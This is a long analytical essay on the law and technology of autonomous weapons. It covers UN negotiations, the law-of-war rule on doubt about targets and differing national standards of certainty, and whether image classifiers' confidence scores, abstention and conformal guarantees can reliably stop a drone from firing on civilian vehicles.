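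On 21 November, the members agreed to spend two years developing an instrument. The expert group will recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the agreement a significant achievement and said the path to a binding treaty remained open. The ICRC called it a missed opportunity and pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

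### Why some states oppose binding rules

Russia says that the law of war already applies fully to these weapons and that it has seen no convincing argument for new prohibitions. It wants each state to choose its own methods of human control. It also claims that the weapons have large advantages and can reduce the harm done in war, much as Arkin argues, but it gave no evidence in its statement to the September meeting. Russia has fielded the V2U, so it would have something to lose from the ICRC's limits.

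The United States has also argued that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that in an earlier round the United States objected that "human judgment and control" was a new term that states understood differently, and that the law of war did not require it. It wanted the group to spell out how existing rules apply to these weapons, and in September it asked for more time to do so. This objection is reasonable when the wording is vague, but weaker against the ICRC's proposed limit on types of target, which is fairly specific.

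In the UN's transcript of another September session, Israel worried that the same phrase could suggest continuous control over a weapon in operation. It said people might exercise their judgement earlier, through the weapon's design, its settings or the decision to activate it. Singapore was commenting on a proposed wording rather than opposing a treaty. It gave the example of air defence, where missiles may arrive within seconds and nobody has time to intervene meaningfully. The ICRC's restriction on targets would allow a defence against missiles, and a drone that can watch a pickup for hours does leave time to intervene.

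Türkiye joined the consensus in September but said the elements should not become a step towards a binding treaty. It did not want them to restrict legitimate research or require states to share source code and training data. It said that it had not joined Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that contains the doubt rule, and that it accepted the text's "must" clauses only to the extent of its existing obligations. India wanted discussions to continue, but warned against stigmatising new technology and said that states face different security conditions.

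The appeal to existing law would be more persuasive if its supporters agreed on what that law requires. Türkiye's reservation shows that they may not. Two states can both promise to obey the law of war and still disagree about whether they must presume that people in a truck are civilians when their status is in doubt.

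## What the law of war requires when a target is in doubt

The main treaty on attacks is Additional Protocol I of 1977, which supplements the Geneva Conventions. Four of its provisions matter when a drone detects a pickup truck and cannot determine whether it is a lawful target.

### The four rules

Article 50(1) covers people, including anyone in the truck. If an attacker is in doubt about whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian".

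Article 52(3) covers objects that people normally use for civilian purposes, such as homes, schools and places of worship. An attacker who is in doubt about whether such an object is contributing to military action must presume that it isn't. The rule seems to cover a pickup on a farm road. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, the lawyers Schmitt and Schauss (2019) think doubt can also rule out attacks on other objects, especially those that become targets only through their use.

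Article 57(2)(a)(i) requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to ..." that the target is a military objective and that the law does not specially protect it. This is a duty to make the effort, so an attacker can fulfil it and still be wrong. According to the international lawyer Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the delegates who drafted the Protocol considered saying that attackers "shall ensure" they had identified the target correctly, but rejected this wording as unrealistic.

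Feasible steps are those that are practically possible in the circumstances, taking account of both military and humanitarian considerations. New Zealand's manual, for example, lets a commander consider the risk to the troops who would have to gather more information. That risk is much smaller when a drone gathers the information. If our drone has the fuel to fly lower and look again, and waiting endangers nobody, attacking at 80 per cent certainty without doing so probably breaches the duty to verify, even if that certainty would otherwise be enough.

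Under Article 57(2)(b), an attacker must cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or specially protected, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. "Apparent" is a harder test to meet than "doubt". If dust lowers the drone's confidence from 97 to 80 per cent during its dive, that does not make it apparent that the truck is civilian. But Sari argues that the duty to verify continues until the attack begins, so an attacker cannot ignore the new doubt.

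It is also unclear to whom the problem must be apparent. Suppose the drone's camera films children climbing into the truck, but nobody is watching and the software has no category for children. The footage then shows the problem, but nobody has recognized it. The ICRC bases its demand for human supervision and an off switch partly on this duty.

### Whom the rules bind

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, including Russia and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, India and Türkiye are not. Customary law, which grows out of what states do and accept as binding, still applies to them. It includes the duties of distinction and verification, but states and lawyers disagree about whether it includes the doubt rule. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, on cyber operations, reports that its experts agreed that customary law presumes people to be civilians in case of doubt, but could not agree that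 it makes the same presumption about objects.

Within an army, the duty to verify falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". During the drafting, Switzerland and Austria thought this could realistically mean only senior commanders, but most states now read it more broadly. The British manual extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative, and the test is whether the person has any discretion over how to carry out the attack. The duty therefore binds both the officer who approved strikes that morning and an operator who can choose whether to release the drone against this truck.

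### How much doubt is too much

The Protocol does not define "doubt". On the strictest reading, any real doubt is enough. The ICRC's 1987 commentary took roughly this view of verification, under which planners must ask for more information even if the doubt is slight. Many lawyers reject this as unworkable, because intelligence in war is rarely complete. Schmitt and Schauss add that states have always attacked some targets despite a degree of doubt.

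The text supports the strict reading because it has no word such as "serious" or "substantial" before "doubt". The drafters also debated an exception to the presumption about objects, for areas of contact with the enemy where the security of the armed forces required it. Supporters thought soldiers would not respect the rule without this exception, but the final text omits it.

A more widely accepted approach is to presume that a person is a civilian when there is enough doubt to make a reasonable attacker in similar circumstances hold fire. A 2009 manual on air and missile warfare takes this approach.

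The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a similar test in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges held that an attacker may not target a person unless it is reasonable to believe, given the attacker's circumstances and information, that the person is a combatant. The person's clothing, activity, age and sex could all be relevant. To secure a conviction, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant.

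The prosecution's burden in *Galić* concerns when a person can be convicted, though it is sometimes treated as the whole of the doubt rule. A criminal court gives the accused the benefit of the doubt, but a commander on the battlefield must give it to the possible civilian. A commander may therefore have broken the rule requiring him to presume civilian status even if he escapes conviction because prosecutors cannot prove that his belief was unreasonable.

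Reasonableness also requires evidence about the particular target. When the same tribunal tried Pavle Strugar for the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, a bare claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls was not enough. The judges looked for credible intelligence and found none.

When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it stated that the presumption of civilian status does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops or preserve the military situation. Under its military manual, the presumption applies only in cases of "substantial doubt". France made a similar reservation about protecting troops.

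The British statement is more plausibly read narrowly, as covering only fairly specific dangers to the troops. An unidentified truck accelerating towards a checkpoint poses such a danger, but one driving along a farm road behind the front usually doesn't. A broader reading could leave little of the rule, since almost any truck that an attacker spares might later carry something that kills a soldier.

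The United States has moved closer to the presumption. The 2016 edition of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* denied that customary law contains the Protocol's two doubt provisions, a position Schmitt and Schauss thought was mistaken. Under the July 2023 edition, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. The change does not settle how strong that information must be. According to Sari, the American standard is an honest and genuine belief, held in good faith, that rests on more than speculation. Being a man of military age, for instance, is not enough to make someone a target.

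### Whether valuable targets justify more doubt

Schmitt and Schauss think it is a mistake to look for a fixed level of certainty. They compare what the attacker hopes to achieve with the harm he risks if he has misidentified the target, so he may accept more uncertainty when the target is more valuable, and less when a mistake would do more harm to civilians.

Let *p* be the probability that the identification is correct, *V* the value of the effect the attacker wants and *U* the harm to civilians if he is wrong. Let *k* be the probability that the weapon destroys what it hits, and *N* how strongly destroying the target would contribute to the wanted effect. The attack passes their test if:

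*V* × *p* × *k* × *N* > *U* × (1 − *p*) × *k*

If the weapon is equally likely to destroy a military truck and a civilian one, *k* cancels out. The attacker then needs *p* to be greater than *U* / (*U* + *NV*). When *N* is 1, this is the expected-harm formula *E* / (*E* + *H*) with different symbols.

Suppose hitting a civilian truck is three times as bad as stopping an ammunition delivery is good. If destroying the truck would certainly stop the delivery, the threshold is 75 per cent and the drone may attack at 80 per cent certainty. But if the enemy has other trucks, so that *N* is only 0.5, the threshold rises to about 86 per cent and the drone must hold fire. The approach is useful here because the commander must consider what destroying the truck would achieve. Schmitt and Schauss stress that nobody can measure these values precisely and that commanders should not apply the formula mechanically.

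There is good support for letting the standard of doubt vary with the circumstances. In 2009 the ICRC advised that it should reflect the available intelligence, the urgency of the situation and the harm a wrong decision could cause, including harm to the attacker's own forces.

But the formula sets no minimum level of certainty. If stopping a suspected truck bomb were worth three times as much as avoiding the civilian deaths, the threshold would fall to 25 per cent. The drone could then attack a truck three times as likely to be civilian as military. Schmitt and Schauss accept that an attacker may not act on mere speculation, but that would not rule out an attack based on a well-founded estimate of 30 per cent.

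Schmitt and Schauss rely on an analogy with proportionality, under which a large military advantage can justify more incidental harm to civilians. The best reply is that proportionality concerns civilians harmed in an attack on a military objective, while the doubt rule helps determine whether the target is a military objective at all. Killing an enemy general may bring a large military advantage, but that advantage does not make it any more likely that the man in the truck is the general.

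If this reply is right, circumstances can raise the certainty an attacker needs, but they cannot lower it so far that he may attack someone he thinks is probably a civilian. If they could, it is hard to see what "considered to be a civilian" would mean. Haque's minimum certainty for soldiers reflects a similar idea. The truck bomb is still a hard case for this position, because a soldier at a crowded checkpoint who waits until he is more than 50 per cent sure may wait too long.

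### The truck under each reading

Suppose the drone has taken every feasible second look and the probability that the truck is a lawful target is still 80 per cent. The standards would lead to different answers. Only Norway's translates neatly into a percentage, so the last column is partly a matter of judgement.

| Standard | Who uses or proposes it | What it implies for the truck |
|---|---|---|
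| Even slight doubt calls for more information | The ICRC's 1987 commentary | Hold fire |
| "Reasonable certainty" | France and Spain | Probably hold fire, because one such truck in five is civilian |
| Doubt that would stop a reasonable attacker | The 2009 air and missile warfare manual | Probably hold fire behind the front, but perhaps not near a threatened position |
| No "substantial doubt" | United Kingdom | Arguable, and a specific danger to troops could decide it |
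| More likely than not | Norway | The attack may go ahead |
| Honest belief based on more than speculation | United States | The attack may go ahead if the commander holds such a belief |
| Value of the target against the harm of a mistake | Schmitt and Schauss | Depends on what destroying the truck would achieve |

Even Norway's standard permits the attack only if the 80 per cent is the chance that the truck is a lawful target, rather than a measure of how closely it resembles the enemy's trucks.

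The American standard raises another difficulty because it depends on somebody's belief. That morning, the commander believed enemy vehicles were using the road. But he has no belief about this truck, which he has never seen, and he does not review the attack before the drone fires.

### Verifying a target with a machine

To see what a machine might contribute, Sari divides verification into four tasks:

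1. Gathering information about the possible target.
2. Assessing how reliable that information is.
3. Deciding whether the target meets the legal definition of a military objective.
4. Confirming that the object about to be attacked is the one to which those findings apply.

People can do all four before launching a guided missile at a known radar, but not before launching an autonomous weapon, because no particular target has been chosen yet. Sari argues that the duty concerns the specific object the weapon will hit, and that knowing rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish that the shape on the camera is a rocket launcher rather than a lorry.

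He compares two kinds of weapon. One is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that seeks out enemy radars. People have already decided that such radars are military objectives, compiled a library of their signals and set how certain a match must be. The Harpy only has to confirm that a signal matches, and the signal is what makes the object a target.

The other is a hypothetical weapon modelled on the SPICE-250, an Israeli guided bomb with image recognition. Sari imagines sending it to search an area for mobile air-defence systems and artillery. It would have to recognise them from learned visual features, choose among them and keep track of the one it chose. The machine would do more of the verification, and the result would depend on how closely those features matched the legal category.

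Our drone has a harder task than either. People can settle the legal status of artillery as a class before launch, but they cannot do this for pickups. The drone would have to infer how the truck is being used, or rely on a resemblance that may have little to do with its use. In almost the same example, the ICRC says that an autonomous weapon meant to strike utility trucks taken over by soldiers carries a high risk of striking similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

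### Whether a human must judge at the moment of attack

The ICRC argues in its 2025 position paper that only people can decide whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes after activation, people must decide beforehand for every strike the weapon might make. The ICRC doubts that anyone can write the necessary judgements into a target profile. It gives the example of a civilian stealing weapons from a military base. He loses his protection from attack during the theft if he is taking them to help the other side, but not if he means to sell them for his own profit, and the theft would look the same on camera either way.

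Sari replies that this is impossible because people cannot finish verifying a particular target before the weapon has found one. If the law requires people to make every legal assessment themselves, no autonomous weapon that selects its own targets could be lawful. Some scholars accept that conclusion, but the ICRC does not. Sari therefore thinks the ICRC should give up its claim that machines may never carry out any part of the legal assessment.

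The ICRC reasonably argues that a commander who has established that only enemy radars could trigger a weapon in a confined area, such as an empty stretch of desert, has in effect verified whichever radar it hits. This reasoning doesn't apply on a farm road, where many of the vehicles that could trigger the drone are civilian. The ICRC would regard sending the drone there as an indiscriminate attack.

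In Sari's own view, Article 57 does not require human judgement at the moment of attack. The article places the duty on those who plan or decide on an attack, but does not specify what tools they must use to fulfil it. Other scholars read it similarly. The lawyer William Boothby, for instance, thinks the text leaves open whether a person or a machine takes the precautions. Richard Moyes of Article 36 disagrees, arguing that the law requires human legal judgement about each military objective at the time of the attack.

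The text favours Sari on this narrow point, since it doesn't explicitly require a person to look at each target just before the strike. But if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than the machine can, he thinks the duty to do everything feasible requires their involvement, other things being equal. The duty may not require this if consulting them would take so long that the military advantage disappeared, provided that the machine can meet the required standard and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians.

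A drone that can circle a road for an hour usually has time to send someone a picture. Enemy jamming may make it impossible to consult a person, but that does not necessarily excuse the commander. In the ICRC's view, choosing an autonomous weapon does not justify skipping a precaution that another available weapon would have allowed. A commander who expected jamming might therefore have to send a piloted aircraft, or wait.

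Once the drone has selected a truck, someone or something has to assess whether the expected harm to nearby civilians is excessive, in addition to verifying the target. Sari sees three ways to handle this. The drone can ask a person, which is slow, or make the assessment itself, which he doubts current AI can do. Designers can also program it to break off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which makes it easier to use lawfully but much less useful to an army.

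### What an order changes

An order does not make an unlawful attack lawful. The duties to verify a target and to hold fire when in doubt depend on what people know and decide, and the Protocol has no exception for rank. Danish and Norwegian military manuals apply the same principle to target lists, where an approved target still needs current intelligence and must be reassessed continually until the attack. The general approval the commander gave that morning therefore does not resolve the doubt about this truck.

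If the commander has intercepted a call about the ammunition, the call may make the strike lawful. A lieutenant with the same evidence would be in the same legal position, but a general without it would not.

Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, a subordinate who commits a war crime under orders escapes responsibility only if he was legally obliged to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not "manifestly unlawful". The United States is not a party to the statute, but its military law also denies this defence if the subordinate knew the order was unlawful or a person of ordinary sense would have known.

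An operator whose commander ordered her to attack the truck at 80 per cent confidence might well have the defence of superior orders, since the order would not be manifestly unlawful. The defence would protect her from punishment, but it would not change the legality of the strike or protect the commander. A drone cannot be criminally responsible, so the defence gives no reason to build one that obeys every order.

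Most mistaken strikes would not lead to a conviction. The Rome Statute punishes intentionally directing an attack at civilians, and someone who honestly takes a farmer's truck for a military one normally lacks that intention. The judges in *Galić* accepted that recklessness, but not negligence, could be enough under the law they were applying. That could matter to an officer who lifts a block. If the screen showed a 20 per cent chance that the truck was civilian, and he lifted the block without any new information, he could hardly claim later that he was unaware of the risk.

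### Whether the law implies a confirmation block

A soldier with a rifle, or an operator who selects each target, can obey the doubt rule by not firing. An autonomous weapon selects its target after the last human check, so its users need some other way to make sure it does not attack when the doubt is too great. The Protocol does not require any particular software for this.

They can limit the weapon to places where everything it might attack is a lawful target, or require a person's approval before each strike. If they do neither, the weapon has to hold fire unless it has confirmed a lawful target to the required standard. A confirmation block makes it do this. A recognition block would not be enough, because the doubt rule also covers people whom the software does not recognise as protected.

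Sari comes close to this conclusion, arguing that a weapon gives effect to the presumption if it does not attack when its confidence in a match falls below a set level. The lawyer Damian Copeland, whom Sari cites, objects that words such as "doubt" seem to refer to human thought, so a state could insist that people apply the rule themselves. Sari replies that the rule prescribes what must happen when the information is inadequate, not who must notice. This reply is persuasive if the software measures the right thing. However, the ICRC warns that technical features do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take precautions, so a commander could not send the drone over the farm road merely because it had a firing block.

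The law does not require an absolute block. Commanders must base their decisions on information from all sources reasonably available to them, and an officer's evidence may remove a doubt that the drone could not resolve. A state can still impose a stricter rule as policy. In 2013, for example, the United States required "near certainty" about the target for counterterrorism strikes outside active battlefields, a standard that Schmitt and Schauss regard as a policy choice.

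The law also does not set a numerical threshold for certainty. Norway's standard implies more than 50 per cent, but other states use phrases that lawyers could translate into quite different figures. According to Sari, a programmed threshold is lawful if a reasonable commander would accept it in the circumstances. A threshold that is lawful over an empty desert may therefore be unlawful over the farm road, and one that is acceptable on the road at night may be too low in the morning, when the farmers drive to market.

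## Whether a machine can tell when it is uncertain

A confirmation block stops a weapon from firing when the software's confidence is too low. It therefore works only if the software is less confident in the cases where it is more likely to be wrong. Arkin's ethical governor depends on this, and a lawyer who would accept a 95 per cent threshold for the pickup truck assumes it. In 2025 and 2026, several researchers tested this assumption on images taken from above.

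### What a confidence score means

An image classifier produces a raw number for each label it can assign, such as "military vehicle" or "civilian vehicle". A standard formula turns these numbers into positive values that add up to one, and the largest is the confidence score. For a truck, the values might be 0.80 and 0.20. The formula does not ensure that labels with a score of 0.80 are right 80 percent of the time, even though the values look like probabilities.

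A classifier is *calibrated* when its scores match how often it is right. In the usual definition, which *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) applies to object detectors, predictions with a score of 0.8 are correct about 80 per cent of the time. To check a drone's software, engineers would collect images of vehicles whose true labels they know, group them by score and count how many in each group the software classified correctly. If 900 of the 1,000 vehicles that scored 0.9 as military are military, the software is calibrated at that level, but if only 700 are, it is overconfident. Researchers often average the gap between score and accuracy over all the scores to get a single figure, the calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated classifier.

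A calibrated score can still be useless. If 5 per cent of the people in a valley are fighters, software that gives everyone a 5 per cent chance of being a fighter is perfectly calibrated, but it cannot tell the fighters from everyone else.

Good calibration overall can also hide bad calibration in one place. Suppose software gives each of 1,000 trucks a 95 per cent chance of being military, and 950 of them are. If 900 of the trucks were on a highway near the front, and 98 per cent of those were military, then only 68 of the 100 on farm roads were military.

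The result also depends on what the testers count as correct. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied thermal images from drones, in which a person fills less than a thousandth of the picture on average. A common training method counts a detection as correct only if the box the software draws overlaps enough with the true one. When a person is four pixels wide, a box two pixels to the side can fail this test while still covering part of the person. Training with this rule made calibration worse, raising the calibration error from 0.069 to 0.076 in the images where people stood out least. A rule based on the distance between the boxes did better. Weapon designers face a harder version of this choice, since "correct" could mean that the box contains a vehicle, a military vehicle or a lawful target.

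### Letting the software abstain

Computer scientists have long studied classifiers that can decline to answer. The software answers when its score passes a threshold and otherwise abstains, just as a drone with a confirmation block holds fire. Raising the threshold usually reduces errors but increases abstentions.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) measured this trade-off in a small experiment with CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures of ten kinds of things, such as cats and trucks. The classifier mislabelled 708 of 10,000 test pictures, about 7 per cent. Gogulapati then had it abstain whenever its confidence was spread too evenly over the labels. It labelled 85 per cent of the pictures, and about 2 per cent of those labels were wrong.

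Errors therefore fell from 708 to about 174. But the classifier also abstained on roughly 1,500 pictures, about two-thirds of which it had labelled correctly. In a weapon, a block would also discard correct identifications, and in many of those cases the weapon would wrongly hold fire.

### When lawful targets are rare

Suppose a drone detects 1,000 people in a valley, of whom 50 are lawful targets. Its software correctly classifies 95 per cent of the lawful targets and 95 per cent of everyone else. On average, it flags 47.5 of the 50 lawful targets as targets, but it also flags 5 per cent of the other 950 people, which is another 47.5. Only half the people it flags are therefore lawful targets, even though the software is 95 per cent accurate.

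For 95 per cent of its flags to be right, the software could wrongly flag only 2.5 of the other 950 people while still catching the same 47.5 lawful targets. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.26 per cent.

The same arithmetic can cause a confirmation block that passed its tests to fail in use. Suppose engineers calibrate the software on images in which half the people are lawful targets. A score of 95 per cent then means odds of 19 to 1 that a person is a lawful target. In the valley, other people outnumber lawful targets by 19 to 1, so the same score means even odds. A block set at 95 per cent would let the drone fire at someone with a 50 per cent chance of being protected.

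Engineers can correct the scores if they know what share of the people or vehicles in the area are lawful targets. But that share can change with the time of day and as a war goes on. According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (Wood, 2026), both Russia and Ukraine have used civilian vehicles for logistics, medical evacuation and assaults because they were short of equipment. An army that loses its trucks may start using pickups, and a drone's camera cannot show how many of the pickups in a valley the army is using.

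### Why scores fail in the field

Good calibration on test images is evidence of good calibration on similar images. In war, the drone may be flying higher than it did in the tests, or filming through smoke with a damaged lens. It may also encounter vehicles that were not in its training data. If the software has only the labels "military" and "civilian", it has to divide its confidence between them even when the image shows a combine harvester. Training sets a boundary between the two labels, so an object far to one side of it can get a very high score without resembling anything in the training data.

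When Zhang and Su put the same person against a different background, the detector's confidence changed. Warm pavement and heat left by vehicles can look like a pedestrian in a coarse thermal image.

*Multiple Distribution Shift* (Ngu, Taparia and colleagues, 2025) tested how weather affects object detection in aerial images. The team included researchers from the US Department of Defense and the US Military Academy. They trained a detector on 1,000 clear-weather images of a city, taken from above in a drone simulator, then tested it on three sets of 1,000 images with mixtures of rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves. They also had the computer learn rules for spotting likely mistakes, such as a pedestrian and a vehicle that overlap, and discarded the detections those rules flagged.

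| Result for the detector trained in clear weather | Clear weather | Mixed weather 1 | Mixed weather 2 | Mixed weather 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detections that were correct | 75% | 35% | 16% | 50% |
| Correct after discarding suspect detections | not reported | 62% | 54% | 65% |
| Objects found | 62% | 27% | 14% | 35% |
| Objects found after discarding | not reported | 25% | 13% | 30% |

This is good evidence that abstaining can help. In the second set, the rules more than tripled the share of detections that were correct and made the detector miss only a few more objects. But 46 per cent of the remaining detections were still wrong. Detectors trained in bad weather started out much better, and the rules added little to them. The tests also took place in a simulated city, and the software only had to tell pedestrians, vehicles, nature and construction apart, which is far easier than deciding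 whether a truck is military.

A block works only if the software's confidence scores fall when its accuracy does, and they may not. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested large models trained on satellite images, using four sets of images degraded in various ways. The models became more overconfident as the images got worse, more so than models trained on ordinary photographs. Two common remedies, rescaling the scores and averaging several models, could not offset the effects of the degradation. A third roughly halved the calibration error under heavy cloud but tripled it on clear images. Having the models abstain when their scores were low did not solve the problem either, because abstention "cannot defer around confidently wrong predictions".

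The most serious technical objection to confirmation blocks is that a system can misidentify a target with a high confidence score. The block works as intended if dust lowers the score for a farmer's truck from 97 to 80 per cent, but if the dust hides the hay bales and the score stays at 97, the drone attacks.

*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) found a similar pattern outside aerial imagery, in corrupted photographs and in cancer images from a different hospital. As the images differed more from the training data, the models became worse at separating easy cases from hard ones when deciding whether to abstain.

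Some newer methods work better when conditions change. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) tested software that locates objects in three dimensions from a vehicle's sensors. When the sensor data were corrupted, ordinary corrections left the software's confidence scores almost as badly calibrated as no correction did. Corrections that accounted for how much of the known data resembled each case did consistently better, and they also improved the scores for object labels when the setting changed from Boston to Singapore. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) reports that new scoring methods also gave better trade-offs between errors and abstentions, including under changed conditions. Neither result shows how well these methods would work in a war.

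An enemy is a harder problem than the weather because an enemy can search for the rare conditions in which the software reports high confidence but is wrong. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) treats the vulnerability of aerial detectors as a matter of security as well as accuracy. Ordinary tests sample the conditions that happen to occur, so they can greatly underestimate how often the software will be wrong when someone is trying to deceive it.

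Fighters can trigger the block and escape by making their trucks hard to identify. Someone who wants to discredit the drone's owner could make a civilian vehicle look military. The block might prevent the resulting strike if the disguise is poor, but not if the disguise produces a high confidence score.

### What the statistical guarantees cover

Some methods come with a mathematical guarantee. The best known is *conformal prediction*, which gives a list of possible labels instead of a single answer. In a common version, it works as follows:

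1. Engineers set aside labelled images that they did not use for training.
2. For each one, they calculate how poorly the true label fits the software's output.
3. They find a cut-off that, say, 95 per cent of the true labels pass.
4. For a new image, the software lists every label that passes the cut-off.

The list will contain the true label at least 95 per cent of the time, on average, however bad the classifier is. A poor classifier produces longer lists. A designer could let the drone fire only when "military" is the sole label on the list.

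That guarantee covers everyone the software looks at, not just the people the drone attacks, so it doesn't mean that 95 per cent of the drone's shots will be right. The guarantee would be met if the list contained the true label for 950 of the 1,000 people in the earlier example, but the 50 mistakes could all be civilians whose list contains only "fighter". If the software also lists only "fighter" for each of the 50 real fighters, the drone will attack 100 people, and half of them will be civilians.

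Gogulapati's method is closer to what a block would require because it limits errors among the answers the software actually gives. It tests possible thresholds on labelled images and accepts one only if a cautious statistical estimate puts the error rate below a chosen limit. Gogulapati could certify a limit of 5 per cent with 1,000 images, but with 250, two of the five scoring methods could not meet that limit at any threshold.

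In a simpler test of one threshold chosen in advance, engineers need 59 consecutive correct answers to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 5 per cent, and 299 to be equally confident that it is below 1 per cent. The answers must come from cases in which the software would have allowed the drone to fire, and someone has to verify each one. For trucks in enemy territory, that might require finding out what each truck was carrying.

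Both guarantees also assume that new cases come from the same population as the test cases. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) shows that the guarantee can fail when only the frequency of each diagnosis changes, even with images from the original test set. Our drone would face a similar change if it flew from a road full of army trucks to one full of farmers. Gogulapati notes that even when the assumption holds, the certified figure is an average rate and does not apply to an individual image.

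Some methods weaken the assumption by protecting against every change up to a certain size, but *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift* (2025) criticises them for producing excessively large lists. If every list contains both "military" and "civilian", the drone never fires.

Other methods work only if conditions change in limited ways. The method in *Certify or Refuse* (2026) allows some kinds of scene to become more common than in the test data, but only up to a fixed multiple, and it assumes that the chance of error for any given image stays the same. That second assumption fails if the enemy starts moving ammunition in pickups, because the trucks may look the same as before even though more of them are now military.

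The methods in *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) generally met their targets of listing the true label 80 or 90 per cent of the time. *Multi-source conformal prediction* (2026) tested a method designed to handle differences between regions, using satellite images from around the world and 62 possible labels. Its lists contained the true label 88.6 per cent of the time, close to the target of 90, though Asia and Europe were harder than the other regions. The typical list had about seven labels, which may be useful to an analyst making a map but would rarely identify a building well enough to justify bombing it.

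Another safeguard is to detect unfamiliar inputs and abstain from classifying them. One method compares the network's internal description of a new image with its descriptions of training images, and flags the image if the difference is too large. Engineers can set the cut-off so that the detector flags only about 1 per cent of familiar images. This does not guarantee that it will catch any given share of unfamiliar images, because those could show anything.

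*Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) tested a detector for unfamiliar images on radar images of military vehicles. It gave four instances of the same model the same 1,345 images. With one setting, one instance flagged 48 per cent of them as unfamiliar and another flagged 92 per cent, although the models classified these images very well on average. A block that relied on this detector could therefore discard about half of the images or nearly all of them, depending on which instance the manufacturer installed. The detector also would not flag an ordinary pickup as unfamiliar, whoever was using it.

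### Recognising an object and judging its status

Calibration requires a correct answer to compare the score with. Engineers can look up the make of a truck, but two military lawyers might watch the same video and disagree about a target's legal status. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) treats ambiguous labels as a separate source of calibration error. If the lawyers disagree about a fifth of the cases, it isn't clear what a score of 95 per cent is supposed to predict.

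Wood thinks critics exaggerate this problem. In a war between regular armies, he argues, distinguishing targets is often "a rather straightforward exercise in object recognition", because tanks are easy to identify and most soldiers wear uniforms. He also thinks machines can recognise surrender. The law protects someone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", so the machine has to recognise conventional signs, such as a white flag, or raised hands and a weapon on the ground, rather than infer what the person is thinking.

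That is a good answer to the claim that surrender is too subtle for any machine to recognise. There is less evidence that machines can recognise it reliably. Wood cites claims from 2015 that South Korean sentry guns could recognise several signs of surrender, but he gives no error rates. A gun that watches a fixed strip of ground also has an easier task than a drone diving at a truck, whose roof may hide the driver's hands. A system that looks for raised hands is a recognition block, so if it misses them, the weapon fires.

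Injury is harder to judge, as Wood accepts. The law protects soldiers who are too wounded or sick to defend themselves, but a badly wounded soldier who keeps shooting remains a lawful target. Suppose a drone's camera shows a soldier lying still beside his rifle. Attacking him is illegal if he is unconscious from a wound, but generally legal if he is asleep. He may also be taking aim. A sharper image could show blood but might still not show whether he can fight.

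Wood replies that attackers are judged legally by the information reasonably available to them. A pilot, for example, cannot be expected to notice what an infantryman in the trench would see. This standard may protect the drone's commander from blame, but the wounded man could still be attacked. Wood also writes that attackers must either be able to recognise incapacitated enemies or be limited to attacking only those who are clearly not incapacitated. The second option is a demanding confirmation block, because failing to see a wound would not be enough to permit the shot.

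In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Contextual Nature of Hors de Combat Status*, Umbrello and Wood imagine a column of tanks that meets enemy soldiers with rifles in an empty desert. They argue that the soldiers may count as out of combat, and therefore protected, because they cannot damage the tanks or call for help. If friendly infantry are walking beside the tanks, the same soldiers become lawful targets because they can shoot the infantry. An image of the soldiers alone would therefore not show whether they are protected.

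They conclude that engineers cannot fully reduce such judgements to programmable categories, and that commanders must keep control of a weapon's general targeting behaviour. Many lawyers would find their reading of the law too generous to the soldiers, and Wood's 2026 article takes a narrower view. But a picture alone cannot settle a target's status on any reading of the law that makes status depend on something outside the frame, as a pickup truck's does.

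Civilians who take a direct part in fighting raise the same difficulty. Wood thinks software can recognise a man pointing a rifle at soldiers. He concedes that it may not detect a lookout, someone calling in mortar fire by phone or someone carrying supplies to a combat unit, and suggests that a cautious program would treat all of them as civilians until it had conclusive evidence. The driver of our truck may be carrying such supplies, so under Wood's cautious program the drone would not fire on the truck without evidence beyond the vehicle's appearance.

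### Whether better sensors would help

In reply to doubts about recognition, Wood says that weapons can combine ordinary cameras with radar, thermal imaging and microphones, and that these sensors are improving.

A second sensor can greatly reduce mistaken identifications. In the valley, the software flagged 95 people, half of them wrongly. Suppose a second sensor is also 95 per cent accurate and its mistakes are independent of the first one's. If the drone may attack only people whom both sensors flag, about 45 lawful targets and 2.4 other people remain. The share of correct flags rises from 50 to 95 per cent, but the drone also misses about two more lawful targets.

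But the two sensors may be wrong about the same people. If the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms, only about 66 per cent of the remaining flags are correct. Wood's own example is a drone that mistakes a cleaner's mop for a rifle. A second camera may pick up the same long handle. Taking another picture with the same camera helps even less if the software makes the same mistake each time.

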